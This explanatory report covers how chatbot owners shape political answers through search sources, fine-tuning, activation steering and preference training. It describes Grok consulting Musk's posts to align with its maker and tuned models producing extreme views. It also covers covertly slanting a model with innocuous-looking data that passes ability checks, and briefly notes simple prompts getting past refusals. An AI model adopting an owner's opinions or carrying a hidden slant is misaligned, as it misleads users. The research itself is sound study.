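Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a contested question, such as which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The searches appeared in the account of its reasoning that Grok shows users. Grok's search tool already had access to everyone's posts, so the slant came from search queries that singled out Musk's.

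xAI explained that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Knowing that it was a product of xAI, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said on the topic, so as to align itself with them. If that is right, nobody had to tell Grok to consult Musk. The explanation is plausible, because a model that has learned who made it can infer whose opinion might count as its own, but it comes from xAI alone and outsiders couldn't inspect the training that led to the behaviour.

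Whatever the cause, a new post by Musk could change Grok's answers as soon as the search tool could find it, without any further work by xAI.

In response, xAI edited the prompt to tell Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The edit targeted the model's reason for searching but did not stop the search tool from returning Musk's posts. xAI's announcement of the edit also addressed searches that had returned Grok's own past posts.

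### Truth Social's AI search

On 6 August 2025 Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, launched a search tool called Truth Search AI. It runs on technology from Perplexity, a company whose chatbot searches the web and cites the pages it used. *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (Axios, 2025) compared Truth Search AI with Perplexity's free public website by putting the same seven questions to both at roughly the same time. Six were political, including "Why was Donald Trump impeached?" and "Did Donald Trump lose the 2020 election?", and the seventh was whether the new "Naked Gun" film was good.

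Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version cited Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR, Esquire and Politico, among others. The two sets of sources did not overlap, yet most of the answers were similar.

Other journalists got similar results. The Verge also found that the tool repeatedly cited a small set of outlets, according to eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity*. Storyboard18's *Donald Trump’s Truth Social challenges Google with Perplexity AI partnership* (2025) reports that when the technology site 404 Media asked the tool about the US economy and Trump's tariffs, its answers were critical and mentioned economic slowdowns.

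Truth Social's users got a much narrower range of sources, but these tests give little evidence that they got different views. One reason may be that most of Axios's questions have settled factual answers, and Fox News reports the outcome of a trial or an election much as other outlets do. Partisan outlets differ more in which stories they run and which details they stress, so questions such as "What are the biggest problems facing the country?" would have been a harder test. 404 Media's questions left more room for opinion, but the tool still did not simply repeat the administration's case.

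Neither company has confirmed a whitelist. Truth Social's announcement mentioned no restrictions, and Trump Media did not answer Axios. A Perplexity spokesperson told Axios that Truth Social was a customer of its API and that Truth Social would have set any limit on sources. The API lets customers choose their sources, a feature that Perplexity had called a top user request that January. Perplexity later rejected suggestions of bias and said that the AI drew on a wide range of sources, according to Storyboard18. That is hard to reconcile with the seven answers Axios got, unless Perplexity was describing its technology in general and not Truth Social's configuration. Axios's results suggest a whitelist, but a ranking rule that favoured the same few outlets could also have produced them.

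### Forced votes with and without search

The October 2026 study of voting advice by Convovo, Tapan Parikh's research studio, provides better evidence that retrieval can affect a chatbot's political choices. Parikh's team asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, through their APIs, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Grok nearly always named the Republican and GPT the Democrat, so the two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

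The two models' searches also differed. According to IBTimes UK, Grok often cited nonpartisan election sites such as Ballotpedia, OpenSecrets and VoteSmart, but also a Christian conservative voter guide (in 39% of its answers), the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action (23%) and X (41%). GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and GPT for those on healthcare and abortion. GPT also looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes ignored their Republican opponents, whereas Grok was more likely to search for both.

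The technology news site TechCrunch then asked Parikh to repeat the test with web search off, and he reran a sample of 30 races that way, giving the models the candidates' names. The table combines these results with figures for safe seats from Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All races, with search | Republican in 92% of answers | Democrat in 97% of answers |
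| Heavily Democratic districts, with search | Republican in 47 of 72 | not reported |
| Heavily Republican districts, with search | not reported | Democrat in 57 of 67 |
| 30 races without search: Democrat | 3 | 24 |
| 30 races without search: Republican | 0 | 1 |
| 30 races without search: declined | 27 | 5 |

Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already...it's in the weights", while for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines the result.

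Thirty races are enough to show that Grok's behaviour changed without search. If it had still picked the Republican in one race out of ten, a random sample of 30 would contain no Republican picks only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The fall from 92% to zero is therefore very unlikely to be chance, as long as the sample was reasonably typical of the 500 races. GPT leaned strongly towards Democrats even without search, naming a Democrat in 24 of the 25 races where it made a choice (96%), almost the same share as with search.

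The sample is too small for finer conclusions. Three Democratic picks don't reveal a hidden Democratic lean in Grok, since a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight. For GPT, 24 picks out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 90%, so the rerun can't show how much search results add to GPT's lean.

The rerun's main problem is that turning search off removes every page at once. Even with a larger sample, it couldn't separate the effect of Grok's queries from the effects of which pages were admitted and how they were ranked. A refusal also doesn't show that a model is neutral. Grok may have declined because it lacked information about the candidates, and it might have given partisan answers if it had been given the same basic facts about each one.

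Grok's choice of queries may also reflect a lean it already had. Bot Mutiny reports that Parikh suspects both models of searching for ways to justify existing leans. That doesn't fit well with his conclusion that Grok's search pattern determines the result, because a model that searches to justify a lean had that lean before it searched. There is some evidence against such a lean in Grok's weights. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which the earlier Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. Yet the same version scored slightly right of centre on economics in the persona study by Bućan and colleagues. The two tests measured different things, and neither used Grok 4.7.

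Hidden instructions could also explain Grok's searches. Every request that Parikh's team sent to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) that the team had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh thinks these may be "hidden instructions". The text might specify which topics Grok should look up or which sites it should prefer, or it might be a routine description of its search tool. If the 30 requests without search carried the same text, that text alone was not enough to make Grok choose Republicans, but it could still have steered the searches when search was on. xAI did not respond to TechCrunch in time.

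Swapping the models' sources would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could save the pages each model found, turn off live search, and give Grok the pages GPT had read and GPT the pages Grok had read. If Grok then chose mostly Democrats, the pages it had found itself must have caused its earlier Republican picks. If it still chose Republicans, the cause would be how it reads the pages, whether because of its weights or the hidden text. Researchers could also keep the queries and the number of pages fixed and change only the share of conservative pages, to measure how strongly each model's choices depend on the balance of its sources.

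### Does the API behave like the app?

OpenAI objected that the study "tested a developer API with a prompt explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that the API doesn't reflect people's experience of ChatGPT. In Parikh's initial test, the consumer versions of both ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend a candidate. In the Princeton audit of real accounts, ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate before the election, which supports OpenAI on this point.

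But the objection is stronger on whether ChatGPT names a candidate than on which party it favours when it does. Parikh told TechCrunch that simple prompts got past the refusals in both consumer apps, and that the recommendations largely matched those from the APIs. CITP Blog reports that in the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's few recommendations after the vote mostly favoured Democrats, as in Parikh's test. The accounts in the audit used no special prompt to force a choice, although the users were asking about an election that was over.

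Anthropic made a similar objection to a study of voting information by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active, because the researchers had collected part of their data through an API (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's answers through the API comparable to those on the website. But it was comparing the accuracy of answers to voters' questions, and the result doesn't carry over to requests for a candidate, where Parikh found a large difference between app and API.

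### Party recommendations in Japan

Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested chatbots in Japan during the last week before the Lower House election of 8 February 2026, in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* The election let them see how a chatbot's sources vary in a country where publishers and parties differ in how much they let AI systems read. Hall's team at Stanford had earlier asked Americans to rate the slant of chatbots' answers. Japanese voters cast one of their votes for a party rather than a person, and this time they could choose among eleven parties, from the Communists to the far-right Sanseito.

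The researchers submitted 36,300 prompts in Japanese, each written as an invented voter who gave their gender, their region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Most of the voters also named the policy that mattered most to them and took a left-wing or right-wing position on it. The researchers told the models to search for current information and then pick one party. They used GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that could search only the web and one that could also search X.

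When the voter stated no policy position, the models showed no common lean to the left. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50% of answers, and the other two models mostly declined. Stating a position changed the answers greatly. When the voter opposed amending the pacifist constitution, the share of Communist recommendations rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on this and other issues but rarely benefited. Four stronger models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern in March.

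Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could read. Major Japanese newspapers use technical barriers against AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, while the Communist Party leaves its whole website open, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 30 web addresses and asked whether each belonged to a news organisation or was public relations. The models reliably recognised the national newspapers and broadcasters but often took *Akahata* for independent journalism. The researchers concede that this isn't simply a mistake, since *Akahata* looks like an independent newspaper, with a masthead, news articles and signed editorials.

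GPT-5 Mini's citations fit this explanation. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42% of its answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. Grok's citations fit it less well. The web-only version drew mostly on newspapers, above all the business daily *Nikkei*, so the barriers evidently did not keep Grok out. Yet opposition to amending the constitution raised its share of Communist recommendations by 97 points, compared with 66 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini hardly ever showed its sources, so its citations can't be used to test the explanation. The researchers say that the citations describe each model's sources but do not explain the differences between models, and they leave separating the effects of search and training to future work.

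The models may also have named the Communist Party because their training text mentioned its defense of the constitution. The order of the party list could have contributed too. Every prompt listed the Communists ahead of Reiwa and the Social Democrats, so a model that picked the first clearly left-wing party would have named the Communists.

A Spanish study suggests that chatbots don't recommend the most left-wing party in every country. For UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?*, researchers sent five AI assistants 1,220 requests for a party recommendation in January 2026. The assistants recommended the governing Socialists most often, and the more left-wing Sumar and Podemos far less often. This result makes a cause specific to Japan more likely, although the Spanish questions mentioned a concern, such as housing, without stating a position on it.

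The Japanese study comes closest to a controlled experiment on sources in its comparison of two versions of Grok. Both used the same model and differed only in the search environment and the prompt wording that told Grok to use it. Adding X changed the overall results very little. The Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 percentage points and the Communists 1.0, while Reiwa gained 1.9. The shift was modestly leftward, contrary to what X's reputation in the United States might suggest. Miyazaki and Hall propose that politicians of all persuasions use X in Japan, where it is the most widely used social network.

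Changes on single issues were much larger than the overall figures suggest. When Grok could search X, the share of Communist recommendations fell from about 92% to 67% for voters who opposed nuclear power, and rose from about 30% to 46% for voters who wanted to let married couples keep separate surnames. These percentages are calculated from the researchers' regression tables. The shifts partly cancelled out, so an owner who adds or removes one big source may change many individual answers while barely changing the chatbot's average lean.

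### Blocks and licences

The barriers in Japan also limit an owner's control over its chatbot's sources. Publishers can refuse access, and Miyazaki and Hall warn that if all the major newspapers enforced their restrictions, chatbots would have to rely more on party websites and social media. An owner can pay for access, as OpenAI has done with several publishers.

Such deals may influence which sources a chatbot cites. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI has content partnerships with the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, three of the four sources that GPT-6.1 Sol cited most in Parikh's test. It did not name the fourth, Wikipedia, as a partner. The overlap doesn't show that the deals caused the citations, because a search engine would probably rank these three large sites highly anyway. It is even weaker evidence that the deals caused GPT's political lean, which remained when Parikh turned search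 off. Comparing a chatbot's citations and answers just before and just after a deal would be a better test.

OpenAI's special arrangements for the midterms come close to such a test. ChatGPT cited Democracy Works less after the election, and the share of all answers citing Ballotpedia also fell, from 38% to 10%, according to CITP Blog. The Associated Press, whose live vote counts OpenAI had added once the polls closed, became ChatGPT's main news source, and the average number of sites cited per answer fell from 7.3 to 5.9. Over the same period, answers to requests for voting advice became more partisan, moving from 0.60 to 0.76 points away from neutral on the auditors' scale, where 3 is the most partisan score. But answers to a repeated set of news questions had almost the same slant as before (−0.93 and −0.92, both towards the Democratic side). The audit can't show whether the change in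 sources caused the change in voting advice.

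## Fine-tuning on selected opinions

Fine-tuning puts the owner's preferred answers into the weights, so the chatbot can give them without any instruction in the system prompt.

### Training on chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses questions that the owner has paired with chosen answers. As in pretraining, the training program adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable, but here the text to predict is the chosen answer, given the question. The quantity the program tries to reduce is the loss:

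*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *θ*)

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the chosen answer, and the sum covers every token of every chosen answer. The loss is high when the model gives the owner's answers a low probability. Suppose the chosen answer on the minimum wage begins with "Yes" and the model gives that word a probability of 10%. The word adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 80%, the word adds only 0.22.

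To lower the loss, the program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect it, and moves each weight a little in the helpful direction:

new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × (slope of *L* at *θ*)

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The program goes through the examples several times, because a single step changes little.

The model uses the same weights for questions about prisons, schools and music, so a training step that makes one answer about the minimum wage more probable can also change its answers on those subjects. Nothing in these formulas prevents this.

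The program can update all the weights or only a small added set. The usual way to do the latter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds to *W*:

adapted matrix = *W* + *s* × *BA*

The number *s* sets the strength of the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin matrices have a width of 64, together they hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. This saves memory and gives the owner a small separate file containing the whole change.

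Political fine-tuning can take very little data and training time. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used between 50 and 200 examples per model, with answers written by a stronger AI model. They trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which any paying developer could use. With 200 examples, four passes and one example per step, training took 800 updates. They also trained 16 LoRA versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, in about 1.3 hours on a single high-end chip, or roughly five minutes per version. An owner would need longer to test and release the result.

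### Early experiments

In 2023, David Rozado began making politically tuned versions of GPT models, including LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. In 2024 he published a comparison of 24 models on 11 political tests. According to the summary in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), most of the models leaned left, and a limited amount of politically aligned text was enough to move a model to a different political position.

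In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on opinions about one topic would change its opinions on others. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five topics. GPT-4 classified the tuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the researchers averaged these values to get a score for each topic.

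Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about any one topic moved it to the right on all six topics, by at least 0.68 points. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race moved its science score from −0.52 to about +0.34. Left-leaning training usually produced smaller shifts, mainly because the models started near the left end of the scale on several topics.

Llama 2, the smaller model, was less consistent. Fine-tuning it on right-leaning answers about crime and guns did not change its views on immigration, and fine-tuning it on right-leaning answers about immigration moved it slightly to the left on crime and guns.

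Chen and colleagues also found that 100 right-leaning answers about gender were enough to shift Llama 2's opinions on economics and race, though hardly at all on immigration. When they mixed 1,000 political answers into a general training set of 52,000 examples, the model's lean still changed substantially. An owner who fine-tunes a chatbot on a large collection of ordinary tasks might therefore change its politics without noticing that 2% of the answers are slanted.

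*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) changed the form of the examples by giving the model two answers to each question, one to move towards and one to move away from, so the method resembles training with a changed reward. The researchers used a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, on two open models with seven and eight billion weights. They took right-leaning material from Truth Social and left-leaning material from political discussions on Reddit. In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, Reda says the team wanted to see whether "about a day on a laptop computer" could override a developer's far more expensive work. The tuned models moved in the intended directions, both on the Political Compass and when another AI model scored their answers.

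These experiments used openly political answers, and an owner who trains a chatbot on posts from Truth Social can guess how its political opinions will change. Later work used material that looks much more harmless.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues, two independent researchers and one from Imperial College London, presented their study at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They wrote 200 questions on economics and prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption and warns against taxing capital, the left-leaning answer favours progressive taxes on income and wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All the answers were defensible and passed automated moderation. The researchers used keyword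 filters and manual checks to keep out other political topics.

They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies about ten other topics. GPT-4.1 itself scored the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how far the average score moved from the original model's for three of the topics and for all ten. Negative numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Topic of the test questions | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
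|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten topics | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

The shifts on new economics questions were −0.23 and +0.26, so the side effects on other topics were nearly as large as the intended effect. Replies to 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have disturbed scores across all topics.

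The balanced set was meant as a control, but it also moved the model slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing associations compared with GPT-4.1's usual output. Subtracting the balanced set's effect leaves a shift of about −0.15 from the right-wing opinions and +0.25 from the left-wing ones. The shifts in the table therefore match partly by coincidence, because of where the original model started.

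Because an AI judge may have its own political leanings, the researchers also ran two tests without one. In the first, the models answered 159 questions by giving only the letter of a left-leaning or a right-leaning option. The copy trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-leaning copy 84%.

The second test used 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and compared the models' answers with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047, on a scale where 1 would be the largest possible gap. Fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised this to 0.072. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics cut it to 0.008, which on this measure almost erased the model's Democratic lean but didn't replace it with a Republican one. The effect varied widely by subject. Left-leaning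 training changed answers on guns a lot, but neither version changed answers about race in America or automation by much.

#### Ordinary business data

Few companies would train a customer-service chatbot on tax theory, so the researchers added training sets that resemble commercial data. One had 62 practical questions on subjects such as pricing and revenue forecasts. Its left-leaning and right-leaning versions produced about three-quarters of the shift that the academic economics set had caused. Another had 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, including advice against forcing staff back to the office because this would burden carers and disabled employees. These 50 answers moved GPT-4.1 left on unrelated topics about 90% as far as the 200 left-leaning economics answers had.

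An owner could therefore change a chatbot's political lean unintentionally, or deliberately with data that looks like routine business training. The tuned models' scores on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the change.

Tone affected the size of the shift. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style without changing their content, the average rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 and the average leftward shift from 0.19 to 0.16.

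#### Extreme answers

Some tuned models also expressed views far more extreme than anything in their training data. The researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. GPT-4.1, again as judge, classed none of the replies from the original model or the balanced copy as extreme, but it classed 28% of those from the copy trained on right-leaning academic economics as extreme, including claims about inherited differences between ethnic groups. In the friendly style, the figure was 2%.

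The 28% is an average over just eight questions, with a confidence interval of 7% to 48%. The rate ranged from 0% on gay marriage to 70% on Jewish people. On a separate set of 85 prompts, many of which pushed the model towards extreme right-wing views, the balanced copy at first scored as badly as the right-leaning one. In a rerun with more replies, it did better than the right-leaning copy but still clearly worse than the original model. Fine-tuning on academic economics of any kind seems to cause part of the extremity.

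#### How far the findings generalise

The Gemma versions moved in the expected directions but less far, by −0.04 with right-leaning economics and +0.09 with left-leaning economics. The balanced set moved Gemma by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning set did. In the two-option test, however, the right-leaning version moved much further than the balanced one, so the result depends on the measure. The evidence for a leftward spread in Gemma is better than for a rightward one.

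The GPT-4.1 results come from one final training run per dataset, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between questions and replies but not between training runs on the same data.

### Examples in a prompt and examples in training

An owner could also put the chosen answers into the system prompt without changing the weights. To compare the two methods, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers as examples and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this shifted the model's answers almost as far as fine-tuning did.

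On the ten other topics, five left-leaning examples produced an average shift of about +0.15, roughly three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning, while five right-leaning examples produced almost no average shift. This may be because GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so the left-leaning examples matched its existing tendencies and the right-leaning ones went against them.

Prompts can still have large effects, as Bućan and colleagues' personas did in both directions. But those personas spelled out the positions, whereas five answers about economics leave the model to infer its positions on other topics. Graham and colleagues also tried a written persona, an economist who values market efficiency. On new economics questions it moved GPT-4.1 further right than fine-tuning did, but on other topics it mostly changed the tone of the answers.

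Mixing in neutral material weakened the effect of fine-tuning. When the researchers added one general example, such as a programming question, for every economics answer, the average leftward shift fell by about half, to +0.10. The rightward shift almost disappeared, at −0.02.

Chen and colleagues found a large effect with one political answer to every 50 or so neutral ones, but those answers were openly political, there were five times as many of them, and the model was older and smaller. These differences may explain the apparent contradiction. Diluting slanted answers with neutral ones probably protects better against incidental slant than against a thousand answers written to express one side's opinions.

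### Why a narrow set of opinions spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model toward a kind of speaker who would hold the selected opinions. This would rely on the same learned associations between opinions that let a persona in a system prompt affect topics it doesn't mention. Training on 200 right-leaning economics answers could adjust 200 opinions separately, or it could make all the model's output more like a conservative economist's. The second change would make all 200 answers more probable at once, and it would also affect replies on other topics.

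Some of the tuned models behaved more like particular characters than like members of a party. The copy that Graham and colleagues trained on the answers of a snobbish lover of classical music moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment, as such a person might. The copy trained on right-leaning academic economics engaged with claims about race and intelligence when a prompt put them in scholarly language, but resisted conspiracy theories. Another copy, trained on pseudoscientific advice about food safety, endorsed challenges to mainstream opinion from both the left and the right. These impressions come from reading the outputs and don't test the mechanism. Graham and colleagues write on their conference poster, "We don't really know the mechanism yet."

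#### Text in Donald Trump's style

One experiment, described in a forum post and not peer reviewed, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on text that was not about politics. The author took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite them in the style of Trump's tweets. GPT-4o mini classed nearly all of the rewritten passages as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass test. The effect was smaller but still present when half the passages kept Wallace's wording.

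The inferred-speaker explanation fits this well, since Trump's style is easy to recognise and the model was trained on a lot of text about his politics. But the Political Compass is sensitive to wording, and a tweet-like style may also have made GPT-4.1 answer more bluntly, regardless of whose style it was. Rewriting the same essay in the style of an equally blunt left-wing speaker would help to tell these explanations apart.

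#### Other explanations

Readers of the post suggested subliminal learning as a possible explanation, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. In the best-known case, a copy of GPT-4.1 that had been told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy trained on those numbers expressed a love of owls too. The text GPT-4o mini wrote while imitating Trump could have passed on political opinions in a similar way. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the original effect appeared only when the same model wrote the text and learned from it. That would count against this explanation, because GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 are different models. But the same post also reports transferring positive feelings about Ronald Reagan and other subjects between model families through normal-looking text. Subliminal learning therefore remains possible,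 both here and in Graham and colleagues' study, where an AI model also wrote the training answers.

Another possibility is that the model has a general left–right setting that training can shift without giving the model the character of a particular speaker. Graham and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who identified "general political neurons", parts of a model that affect its stance on many topics at once. An odd result from their own questions about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork, also suggests this. The original GPT-4.1 chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the copy with right-leaning economics and 36% for the left-leaning copy. A conservative economist has no reason to prefer turning right, so this looks more like an association between words than the character of a speaker. But a general left–right setting can't easily explain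 the classical music lover, who moved both left and right.

Slides by Soligo (2025) describe models that became harmful in general after training on insecure computer code, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice. In each model, the change appeared as a direction in its internal signals, meaning a consistent difference from the original model's signals. These directions were very similar across models, and removing one of them largely restored normal behaviour even in models trained on other data. Different narrow datasets can therefore shift the same internal feature, but this does not establish whether political fine-tuning works in the same way or whether the feature represents a speaker.

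Fine-tuning may also weaken the safety training that normally suppresses extreme replies, which could explain the balanced copy's poor results on leading prompts. It can't explain the other results, because a general loss of restraint would not shift a model left or right to match the answers it was trained on.

It is also unclear how far the shifts spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the shifts weakened as questions moved further from politics, although they still affected a task that measured gender bias. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning results fit this pattern, with a smaller shift on cultural taste than on criminal justice, but their left-leaning results showed the same shift of +0.20 on both.

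### A position or a manner of speaking?

A fine-tuned model might sound conservative without consistently taking conservative positions. It could have learned to write "free enterprise" and "big government" while its choices stayed much the same. An AI judge that reacts to such phrases would then report a political shift when mainly the model's vocabulary had changed.

Chen and colleagues considered this objection and gave their models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions written by people. The shifts went in the expected directions on that test too. Graham and colleagues' test is harder to dismiss because its answers are single letters, which have no writing style.

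In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) set a more demanding task by dividing American politics into five positions, from "Progressive-Left" to "Conservative-Right", and training three open models to represent each one. Adjacent positions share much of their vocabulary, so a model that had learned only how the left talks would have trouble distinguishing the two furthest-left positions. On energy, for instance, the furthest-left position would ban fossil fuels immediately, while its neighbour would phase them out over a decade.

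*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians and placed the politicians on the left–right scale according to whose bills they had co-sponsored in Congress. They trained the models first towards the left or right in general, then towards one of the five positions. The models learned to answer political questions, fill gaps in party manifestos, rank statements and analyse bills. The researchers tested the models by having them rank statements, take political tests and vote on bills, and compared the votes with those of real politicians.

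Fine-tuning made the models significantly better at representing the five positions, and adding an instruction to adopt a position improved them only slightly more. The voting test is the most relevant because a vote depends on what a bill would do, not on how the model phrases its reply. The result supports the claim that fine-tuning teaches positions. But the training tasks included ranking statements and reading bills, so the tests partly repeated what the models had practised. A fairer test would use both a format and a topic new to the model.

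Instructions had a small benefit in Paschalides and colleagues' study, whereas personas had a large effect in Bućan and colleagues' audit, probably because the models were different. Paschalides and colleagues started from base models not yet fine-tuned for specific tasks, while Bućan and colleagues tested finished chatbots that developers had trained to follow a system prompt. An instruction can also add little when fine-tuning has already moved the model to the position the instruction asks for.

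Training a chatbot to write in a certain style can also change its political positions, so an owner may not be able to fully separate the two. The Trump experiment changed only the style, yet the positions shifted. When Graham and colleagues softened the style of the economics answers, the positions shifted less.

### Steering without retraining

Activation steering is a recent alternative to fine-tuning that changes a model's activations while it writes an answer. Activations are the numbers that each part of the model computes from the text and passes to the next part. The method leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't require training the model further or using a longer prompt.

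In July 2025, Gurgurov and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model from Meta. They fed the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and recorded the output of its attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. For each head they trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The best one was right 90% of the time. They then selected the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total, and calculated a direction for each:

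*v* = (average for conservative texts − average for liberal texts) ÷ length of that difference

While the model was answering, they added a multiple of *v* to the head's output to make it more conservative, or subtracted it to make it more liberal:

steered output = original output ± *α* × *σ* × *v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and *σ* adjusts it to that head's normal variation. On the Political Compass, the model moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the question. Directions calculated from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

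An owner could turn such a push up, down or off at any time, but it can damage the answers. At the strength the researchers highlighted, almost all the English answers remained usable. In Turkish, a push towards liberal views left about 33 of the 62 propositions without a valid answer, compared with fewer than one before the push. The researchers tested steering on only one small model and made it choose from fixed options, so the experiment doesn't show whether a steered chatbot would still argue coherently in an ordinary conversation.

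## Rater guidelines and preference training

In preference training, the model writes the answers and raters choose between them using the owner's rules, whereas fine-tuning a chatbot on selected opinions requires the owner to supply the answers.

### From a rule to a reward

Suppose an owner adds this line to its rater guidelines: "Prefer the answer that pays more attention to the costs of regulation." The model then writes two answers about raising the minimum wage. Answer A focuses on the jobs that employers might cut, and answer B on the workers who would escape poverty. Half the raters preferred A under the old guidelines, and 70% prefer it under the new ones.

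The developer collects thousands of such choices and uses them to train the reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual way of connecting scores with choices, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

*P*(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training program adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all pairs.

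A 70% majority for one of the two minimum-wage answers corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85 between their scores. Under the old guidelines, the gap was zero. Only the gap has meaning, since adding 10 points to every score would leave all the probabilities the same.

The reward model receives the answers and the raters' choices but not the guidelines, so it learns which features of an answer predict those choices. This lets it score answers about rent control or food safety that no rater has read. It can also learn the wrong feature. If the answers that dwelt on the costs of regulation happened to be shorter, it might learn to favour short answers.

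### From a reward to a changed answer

The developer next trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores. If the score were all that counted, the chatbot could end up repeating whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage, called the reference model:

quantity to maximise = average reward − *β* × (divergence from the reference model)

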